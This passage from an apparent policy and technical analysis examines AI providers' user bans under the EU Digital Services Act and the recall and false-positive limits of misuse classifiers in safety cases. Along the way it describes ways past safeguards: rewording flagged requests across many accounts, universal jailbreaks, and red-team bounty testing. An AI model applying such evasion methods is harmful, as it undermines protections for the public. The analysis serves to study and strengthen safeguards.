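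| Duty | Services it covers |
|---|---|
| Explain moderation in the terms, including algorithmic decisions and human review | All intermediary services |
| Report at least yearly on complaints, reversals and the possible error rate of automated moderation | All intermediary services except most small firms |
| Give a banned user a clear and specific statement of reasons | Hosting services |
| Offer a free complaint process for at least six months, with decisions not made solely by automated means | Online platforms except most small firms |
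| Take part in disputes before an independent body | Online platforms except most small firms |

The statement of reasons must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, the rule that the user broke and how to challenge the ban. The duty applies when the ban is based on information that the user provided. It probably doesn't cover a ban for signing up from an unsupported country, so many of the technical closures in Anthropic's totals would fall outside it.

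The Act also requires online platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal content before suspending them. When deciding whether to suspend someone, a platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. The share matters because the number of illegal items, like a count of flags, means little without the total.

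It is unsettled how far these duties apply to private conversations with a chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation is based on the search function. They think regulators could treat the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate it separately.

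The designation doesn't by itself give banned users a right to an independent dispute body, because that right applies to online platforms and not to search engines. But it may help them indirectly. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. If wrongful bans count as a risk to fundamental rights, these researchers might be able to measure them.

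Anthropic calculated that it averaged well below 45 million monthly EU users in the six months to October 2025, so on those figures these additional duties did not apply to it. It considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be covered by the Act. The overview of its first report, Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), covers May to December 2025. It describes the company's classifiers, hash matching, blocking of web addresses and action against accounts, but contains no counts or error rates. The data are in separate templates, which cover only the features within the Act's scope and can't be compared directly with the 1.45 million bans Anthropic reported for the second half of 2025.

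OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and possible errors, but gives no error rate for account closures. It describes reviewer training and cites a 42% improvement in a moderation model's area under the precision-recall curve on an internal test. That score summarises the model's precision at different levels of recall, but doesn't measure how often OpenAI closes accounts by mistake.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company counts warnings as suspensions of service and may record several actions for one piece of content. Reading the suspensions as bans would therefore overstate the number of people who lost access.

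### How much to tell a banned user

The law requires reasons because users need them to appeal. In *ChatGPT Pro account deactivated during second month of subscription without specific explanation*, a user can't tell whether the cause was security terminology, a billing problem or a fault, and writes, "I cannot respond meaningfully or correct anything." In the *Account Deactivated* thread, a user with a similar complaint was told that OpenAI could give no further information about its decision.

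If the provider tells the penetration tester that it banned her for requesting an exploit on 3 June, she can send the client's written permission for that test. If it mentions only "cyber abuse", she has to guess which of several hundred conversations led to the ban. If she guesses wrong, the reviewer will see no new evidence about the relevant conversation. Vague reasons therefore make valid appeals less likely to succeed, which also makes the number of overturned bans a less reliable measure of wrongful bans.

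A detailed explanation of a ban can also help attackers evade detection. Someone who learns which message led to a ban can reword it and try again from another account. With many accounts, an attacker could gradually work out what the detector catches. This is a serious objection to publishing scores, thresholds or the exact features that raised a flag.

The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker objection to telling banned users which rule and which conversation led to the ban. Attackers already learn from visible blocks and fallbacks which requests fail, and they can test new wordings without losing an account each time. An innocent user who gets no reasons has no comparable way to find out what triggered the ban. The Act leaves some room here, since reasons need only be as specific as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances".

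Bans of coordinated groups are harder. If a provider linked 50 accounts through a payment card or a shared device, revealing the link would show the group what to change next time. The provider could reasonably withhold that detail, but then someone independent should check it, because an innocent person who shared the device can't rebut evidence they never see.

Social media companies already face such outside review in Europe. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, ruled for the user in more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. People bring only disputed cases, so this figure doesn't measure how often moderation is wrong overall. According to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, some users won because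 the platform never sent the disputed content. An AI provider that refused to show its evidence would lose in the same way, although under the Act such a body can't force it to restore the account.

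## How much detection a safety case can claim

A provider that limits its wrongful bans also limits how much misuse it can catch with bans. Safety cases have to account for this limit, because they are sound only if they describe detectors that the provider is willing to keep running.

### The example by Clymer and colleagues

Clymer and colleagues wrote their example safety case for a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm without safeguards. Its top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise expected harm by more than a stated threshold. The developer could measure that harm in deaths per year or in money. The case covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

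The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. Testers may reword the requests, take them in any order and use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks for sale on the dark web. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. It then adds the time needed to get around bans. If a tester triggers nine bans and a separate team finds that each takes five days to get around, the developer adds 45 days.

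An "uplift model" converts this time into risk:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, S(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long people persist before giving up. The developer calculates the expected harm with the guarded assistant and without any assistant, and the difference has to stay below the threshold.

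The safeguards change S(t). If a novice would send an unguarded model Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

S_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = S_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose a plan needs 100 answers and a novice can use five a day, so the novice needs 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, 45 of them because of bans, the novice needs 80 days. If 90% of attempts last at least 20 days but only 30% last at least 80, the safeguards prevent two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise have got all their answers.

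The developer keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily but checked that choice with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to pass the threshold.

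### No limit on false positives

Clymer and colleagues set no limit on false positives in the main text or the six appendices. Their warning that overly conservative evaluations could amount to "crying wolf" is about the burden on AI companies, not on users whom a classifier wrongly blocks. They also want the safeguards in the test to reduce the red team's success as much as possible, which a system could do perfectly by refusing every request. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about training models to be harmless, where refusing everything is a trivial solution that gives up on being helpful.

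No provider would keep running a system that refuses everything. Even if a safety case only has to show safety, an argument that relies on such a system being safe fails once the provider loosens it.

In the example above, suppose innocent users complain about bans and the developer raises the ban threshold. The same red team now triggers three bans instead of nine. Evasion takes 30 days instead of 60, and the whole plan takes 50 days. If half of all attempts last that long, the share of attempts that get all their answers rises from 30% to 50%. The risk from the guarded assistant grows by two-thirds, although the model and the attackers are the same.

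### Will the safeguards stay in place?

The last main claim in the example case is that the safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the model is available. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with the developer's procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

This argument leaves out legitimate users. They can't remove a classifier themselves, but they have good reason to want it loosened, and they can pressure the developer to do so by complaining, canceling subscriptions or moving to a competitor. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August to block less, which made any recall measured on the June version out of date. Nobody outside the company knows how much complaints contributed to the change.

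The developer's continuous testing partly addresses this problem. If the red team attacks the live system, its results will soon show that evasion has become easier, and the developer can respond within the month. But the procedures require action only when the estimated risk rises, so the developer doesn't have to retest before it loosens a threshold, which would be the best time to find a problem.

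Safeguards can also fail to run by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

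At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, we would expect an average of 0.5 malicious people among 50,000, so the lapse may well have done no harm. But the classifiers' recall on this traffic was zero for 11 months, and without logs the company will struggle to find out whether anyone took advantage. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report described regular tests to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on its own service and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, yet the lapse lasted until April.

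### The recall ceiling

Suppose a provider requires a share p of its bans to be correct. Rearranging the precision formula gives the highest false positive rate it can allow:

F = [b / (1 − b)] × R × (1 − p) / p

On a graph of recall against the false positive rate, this requirement is a straight line from the origin. The detector meets it only where its curve lies on or above the line. The highest recall on that part of the curve is the detector's recall ceiling, and a safety case that relies on those bans can't claim higher recall.

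A new hypothetical detector, which gives each account a score, illustrates how low the ceiling can be. The scores of legitimate accounts follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and those of malicious accounts follow a curve of the same width centred four standard deviations higher. This detector has an AUROC of 0.998, which most researchers would consider excellent.

| False positive rate | Recall | Innocent accounts flagged among 10 million |
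|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 61% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 40% | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 23% | 10 |

Suppose that the provider bans automatically, 100 of its 10 million accounts are malicious, and at least half of the bans must be correct, so it can ban no more innocent users than malicious ones. At a recall of 40%, it would ban 40 malicious users and 100 innocent ones, which is too many. At 23%, it would ban 23 malicious users and 10 innocent ones, so it could lower the threshold and still meet the requirement. The highest recall that meets the requirement is about 30%, where the provider would ban about 30 of each and the false positive rate is 3 in a million.

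Anyone who quoted the 95% from the first row in a safety case would therefore claim about three times as much detection as the bans provide. The ceiling also rises with the base rate. It would be 12% with 10 malicious accounts among the 10 million, and 55% with 1,000.

The assumption of normal curves favors the detector. At the ceiling, the threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average legitimate account, and very few innocent users score that high on a normal curve. But real services have legitimate specialists such as penetration testers and toxicologists. Suppose just 1,000 of the 10 million accounts belong to such specialists, and their scores look exactly like those of attackers. At any threshold, the detector then flags at least ten of these specialists for each malicious user, so its precision can't exceed about 9%. No threshold makes half of the bans correct, so the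 recall ceiling for automatic bans is zero. Verified access helps because it lets the provider treat these 1,000 people separately.

### Blocks have a higher ceiling than bans

A provider can tolerate far more mistakes when it only blocks a response. The next table shows the same detector's ceiling at different levels of precision.

| Share of flags that must be correct | Highest false positive rate | Recall ceiling | Innocent accounts flagged |
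|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.14 in a million | 13% | 1 |
| 50% | 3 in a million | 30% | 30 |
| 10% | 49 in a million | 54% | 490 |
| 1% | 790 in a million | 80% | 7,900 |
| 0.1% | 9,500 in a million | 95% | 95,000 |

If the provider is willing to block 99 innocent users for every malicious one, its safety case can claim 80% recall for blocks. This is a good reason to think detection is useful despite the ceiling, but the case needs separate recall figures for blocks and bans.

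A developer using the method of Clymer and colleagues could easily confuse the two. Suppose the test system counts a ban against a tester whenever they cross the blocking threshold, but the live service bans people only at a much stricter threshold. With the figures above, the test would catch 80% of malicious accounts instead of 30% and add far too much time for bans, so the developer would be taking credit for bans it is unwilling to carry out.

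### Reviewers and second detectors

Human review raises the recall a safety case can claim, because reviewers clear most of the innocent users the detector flags. The reviewers in an earlier example clear 99% of the innocent accounts and confirm 80% of the malicious ones. With their help, the provider can lower its threshold until the detector flags 78 malicious accounts and about 6,200 innocent ones. After review it bans 62 of each, so half of the bans are still correct, and recall rises from 30% to 62%.

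That result depends on the reviewers recognising most of the real cases. If they confirmed only 40% of the malicious accounts, the ceiling would drop to 28%, slightly below what the detector achieves with no review. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, describes a similar loss in a system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. A filter applied to the system's alarms cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true positives. The numbers don't carry over to customer accounts, but the system faced the same problem of too many alarms for a small staff, who review about 50 cases a week by hand.

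A second detector can help even more if its errors are independent of the first one's. Averaging the scores of two equally good, independent detectors moves the two curves from 4 to about 5.7 standard deviations apart, and the highest recall at which half of bans are correct rises from 30% to 91%. Most of this gain disappears when the detectors' errors are correlated. The ceiling is 59% with a correlation of 0.5 and 40% with a correlation of 0.8. A safety case that relies on several detectors should therefore report the recall and false positive rate measured for the detectors together, not calculated from separate tests.

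### How many blocks can severe harm justify?

Another reply is that the ceiling only reflects how many false positives a provider happens to tolerate, and that a provider facing a possible catastrophe should tolerate more. The cost rule supports this. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, as assumed earlier, the provider should block at any likelihood ratio above about ten. The detector with normal curves would then have a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, which means blocking 50,000 innocent people.

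If a miss is ten times worse than that, the rule lowers the threshold until recall reaches 98%. The provider then catches about five more malicious users and blocks another 178,000 innocent ones. Severe harm can justify this, but recall rises only slightly because the detector was already catching most of the malicious users it could detect.

Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it blocked biology on Fable 5, but it had been less sure a few months earlier. Its February risk report also discusses entirely new biological weapons, which might be far more destructive than known ones. Anthropic warned in the report that extending its classifiers to every relevant use could seriously harm beneficial research, and said it was unclear whether any way of reaching very low risk would justify the harm to society.

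A larger budget raises the ceiling only while the provider keeps it, which was about two months for biology on Fable 5. A safety case that covers a model's whole time on the market should use the budget the provider expects to maintain and make a separate, dated claim for any stricter launch period.

### Attackers who need dozens of answers

The most promising reply is that a serious attacker has to evade the detector many times. In the February report, Anthropic expects a non-expert who wants to make a biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If the detector catches each request with probability r, and the requests are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of k requests is

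1 − (1 − r)^k

A detector with 10% recall per request has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 24 requests. With 30% recall, the chance is 99.98%.

Innocent users also send many requests, so their false flags accumulate. Suppose the detector with normal curves scores single requests, any flag leads to a ban, and an innocent user sends 1,000 requests. For half of the bans to be correct, the false positive rate per request can be at most about 7 in a billion. Recall per request drops to about 5%, but recall per account reaches 69% over 24 independent requests. It is 30% when each account gets a single score, so repetition does raise the maximum recall.

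This gain depends on the detector having an independent chance of catching each request. If it instead recognises either everything an attacker sends or nothing, the chance of catching the attacker stays at 5% even after 24 requests. Real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that half of the attackers are careless, and the detector catches 59% of their requests. The other half disguise their requests well, and it catches 1% of those. Average recall per request is 30%, so the formula gives a 99.98% chance of catching an attacker who sends 24 requests. But the detector would catch practically all of the careless attackers and only 21% of the careful ones, or 61% overall.

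A universal jailbreak makes misses correlated, because a method that gets one question past the classifier also works for the next. Anthropic recognises this and argues that jailbreaks which work across a whole field and preserve the model's abilities are rare. It doesn't multiply the probabilities of individual misses. In an earlier analysis quoted in the February report, the company expected publicly known jailbreaks of this kind to be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

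That expectation would allow an attacker 9 to 18 days with a working jailbreak over a 90-day project. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. At that rate, the attacker would get 27 to 54 answers. But waiting for a working jailbreak would slow the project, and Anthropic adds that most jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic also knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since it introduced the stronger classifiers in May 2025. The ones it learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

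The reply fails altogether when a few answers are enough to cause significant harm. Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It thinks this is less likely, but it is also less confident in its safeguards against it. Clymer and colleagues say that a safety case like theirs is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm.

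### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind added safety cases for misuse to its safety framework in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September, it said it reviews them before launching a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Shah and colleagues give the fullest account, and propose testing the assumptions behind each safety case. For example, a case might assume that a classifier detects questions about the formulation step of a biological weapon. A red team looks for such questions that the classifier misses, and the developer then decides whether the case still holds or the safeguards need more work.

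Unlike Clymer and colleagues, they discuss false positives directly. They describe a trade-off between catching more misuse attempts and flagging fewer harmless queries, and they consider responses that would bother innocent users less, such as adding an instruction to the model instead of ending the chat. But they don't use this trade-off to limit what the case may claim. They expect early safety cases to rely heavily on qualitative evidence, and they call the method for converting red-team results into a number that could decide a launch "underdeveloped".

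*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that Google DeepMind's safety cases have more detailed inputs than other providers' do, but that the company gives no quantified confidence level or safety margin. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still sets no minimum recall or maximum false positive rate for misuse detection. Google requires an internal body to find the remaining risk "acceptable", based on factors such as test results, the scale of the release and the safeguards on other companies' models.

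One of the factors Google plans to consider is how often people have tried to misuse similar models, which is an estimate of the base rate. The ceiling depends on the base rate, the detector's curve and the precision Google requires. Google may have the last two internally, but a reader of the framework can't work out what recall would be enough for a launch.

### Figures in Anthropic's risk reports

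Anthropic's February 2026 report is a better test of current practice than a framework because it contains an argument about models on the market. Anthropic concludes that the models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons is "very low but not negligible". Its evidence for the classifiers comes mostly from a bounty programme with over 100 active participants a month, who try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions and can earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The company also pays specialists to search online black markets for jailbreaks.

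Anthropic has redacted parts of the discussion of these safeguards, and what remains includes neither a recall figure nor a false positive rate. Omitting them is partly reasonable, since the argument rests on how hard jailbreaks are to find, not on the share of requests caught. But false positives still affect the argument. Anthropic lists the impact on legitimate users as a factor in how it responds to a new jailbreak, so its tolerance for false positives influences how long a jailbreak keeps working.

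In its safeguards report of May 2025, Anthropic said it used more powerful classifiers offline, after the conversation, to look for jailbreaks that the live ones had missed. This could have provided an estimate of missed misuse on real traffic, but by February the company had made it a lower priority because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough".

Anthropic has a partial safeguard against silently loosening its classifiers. It said in February that it had changed them repeatedly, to make them more robust and to reduce costs, and that it generally ran a dedicated bounty before a significant change. It didn't say what counts as significant.

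According to Mowshowitz, the August report retroactively raised the February risk rating from "very low" to "low". Correcting an old claim in public seems to be how a safety case ought to work. The change also shows how little a company commits to when it rates risk in words, because a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk rose tenfold or the company just became less sure of the same estimate.

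### What a recall claim should specify

Research papers on detectors often report their results more completely than safety documents do. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text-moderation service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The paper defines what counts as a flag, identifies the system version, and gives recall and false positive rates with margins of error. It also calculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, using the lowest plausible recall and the highest plausible false positive rate.

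A safety case could do the same at the much lower base rates of serious misuse. The table shows an example claim, with invented figures, for the detector with normal curves.

| | Blocks | Automatic bans |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier version | 4.2, in use since 1 December | 4.2, in use since 1 December |
| Unit | Accounts, over 30 days | Accounts, over 30 days |
| Threshold (standard deviations above the average legitimate score) | 3.1 | 4.5 |
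| Recall on 400 red-team accounts | 82% (plausible range 78–85%) | 30% (26–35%) |
| False positive rate on live traffic | 0.1% | 3 in a million |
| Precision if 1 account in 100,000 is malicious | 0.8% | 50% |

A detector's recall is little evidence that a provider can use it unless the false positive rate is also known. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a study of AI agents that screen email for phishing, sharply lowers a detector's score once it blocks more than about 10% of legitimate emails, however many attacks it catches. The paper recommends that each organisation choose its own limit. For automatic bans at an AI provider, the limit would have to be thousands of times lower than 10%.

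The claim also needs to describe the harmless cases in the test and give their number. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tested a scanner for malicious add-ons to AI agents. It caught 250 of 270 malicious add-ons and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. With so few harmless cases, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.4%. According to the paper, the result also reflects the reporting threshold and the use of harmless examples that a generator had produced to contain nothing malicious.

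Confirming a false positive rate of 3 in a million this way would take about a million harmless accounts, so it is far easier to check bans by reviewing them directly. The invented case would have only about 60 bans. If investigators found 30 of them correct, precision would be between 38% and 62%. They could then calculate the false positive rate from the number of wrongful bans.

A safety case should also state how much of the model's use the detector covers. In February, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biology classifiers. It had also exempted a few hundred other users and its service for cleared US government staff. These exemptions may be well justified, but the classifiers block nothing on those accounts. If a detector has 82% recall where it runs, and a tenth of malicious users reach the model by a route it doesn't cover, overall recall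 is 74%. The contractor platforms were one such route, which Anthropic had left open unintentionally.

Finally, the provider should say in advance which changes will trigger a retest. These should include a new classifier, a higher threshold, a new exemption for a large group, an extra strike before a ban, and a sharp fall in the number of flags. The 85% drop in biology fallbacks on Fable 5 should trigger a retest under any sensible rule. The provider should retest before the change takes effect, because the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for repairs is meant for unexpected problems, not for the provider's own decision to loosen a threshold.

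A provider could avoid some of these retests by giving the red team looser thresholds than the live system has, which Shah and colleagues suggest as a way to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might put in. It could choose the loosest setting it can imagine adopting under pressure from users and build the safety case on the recall measured there. The safety case would claim less detection at launch, but the claim would still hold if complaints led the provider to loosen its thresholds to that setting.
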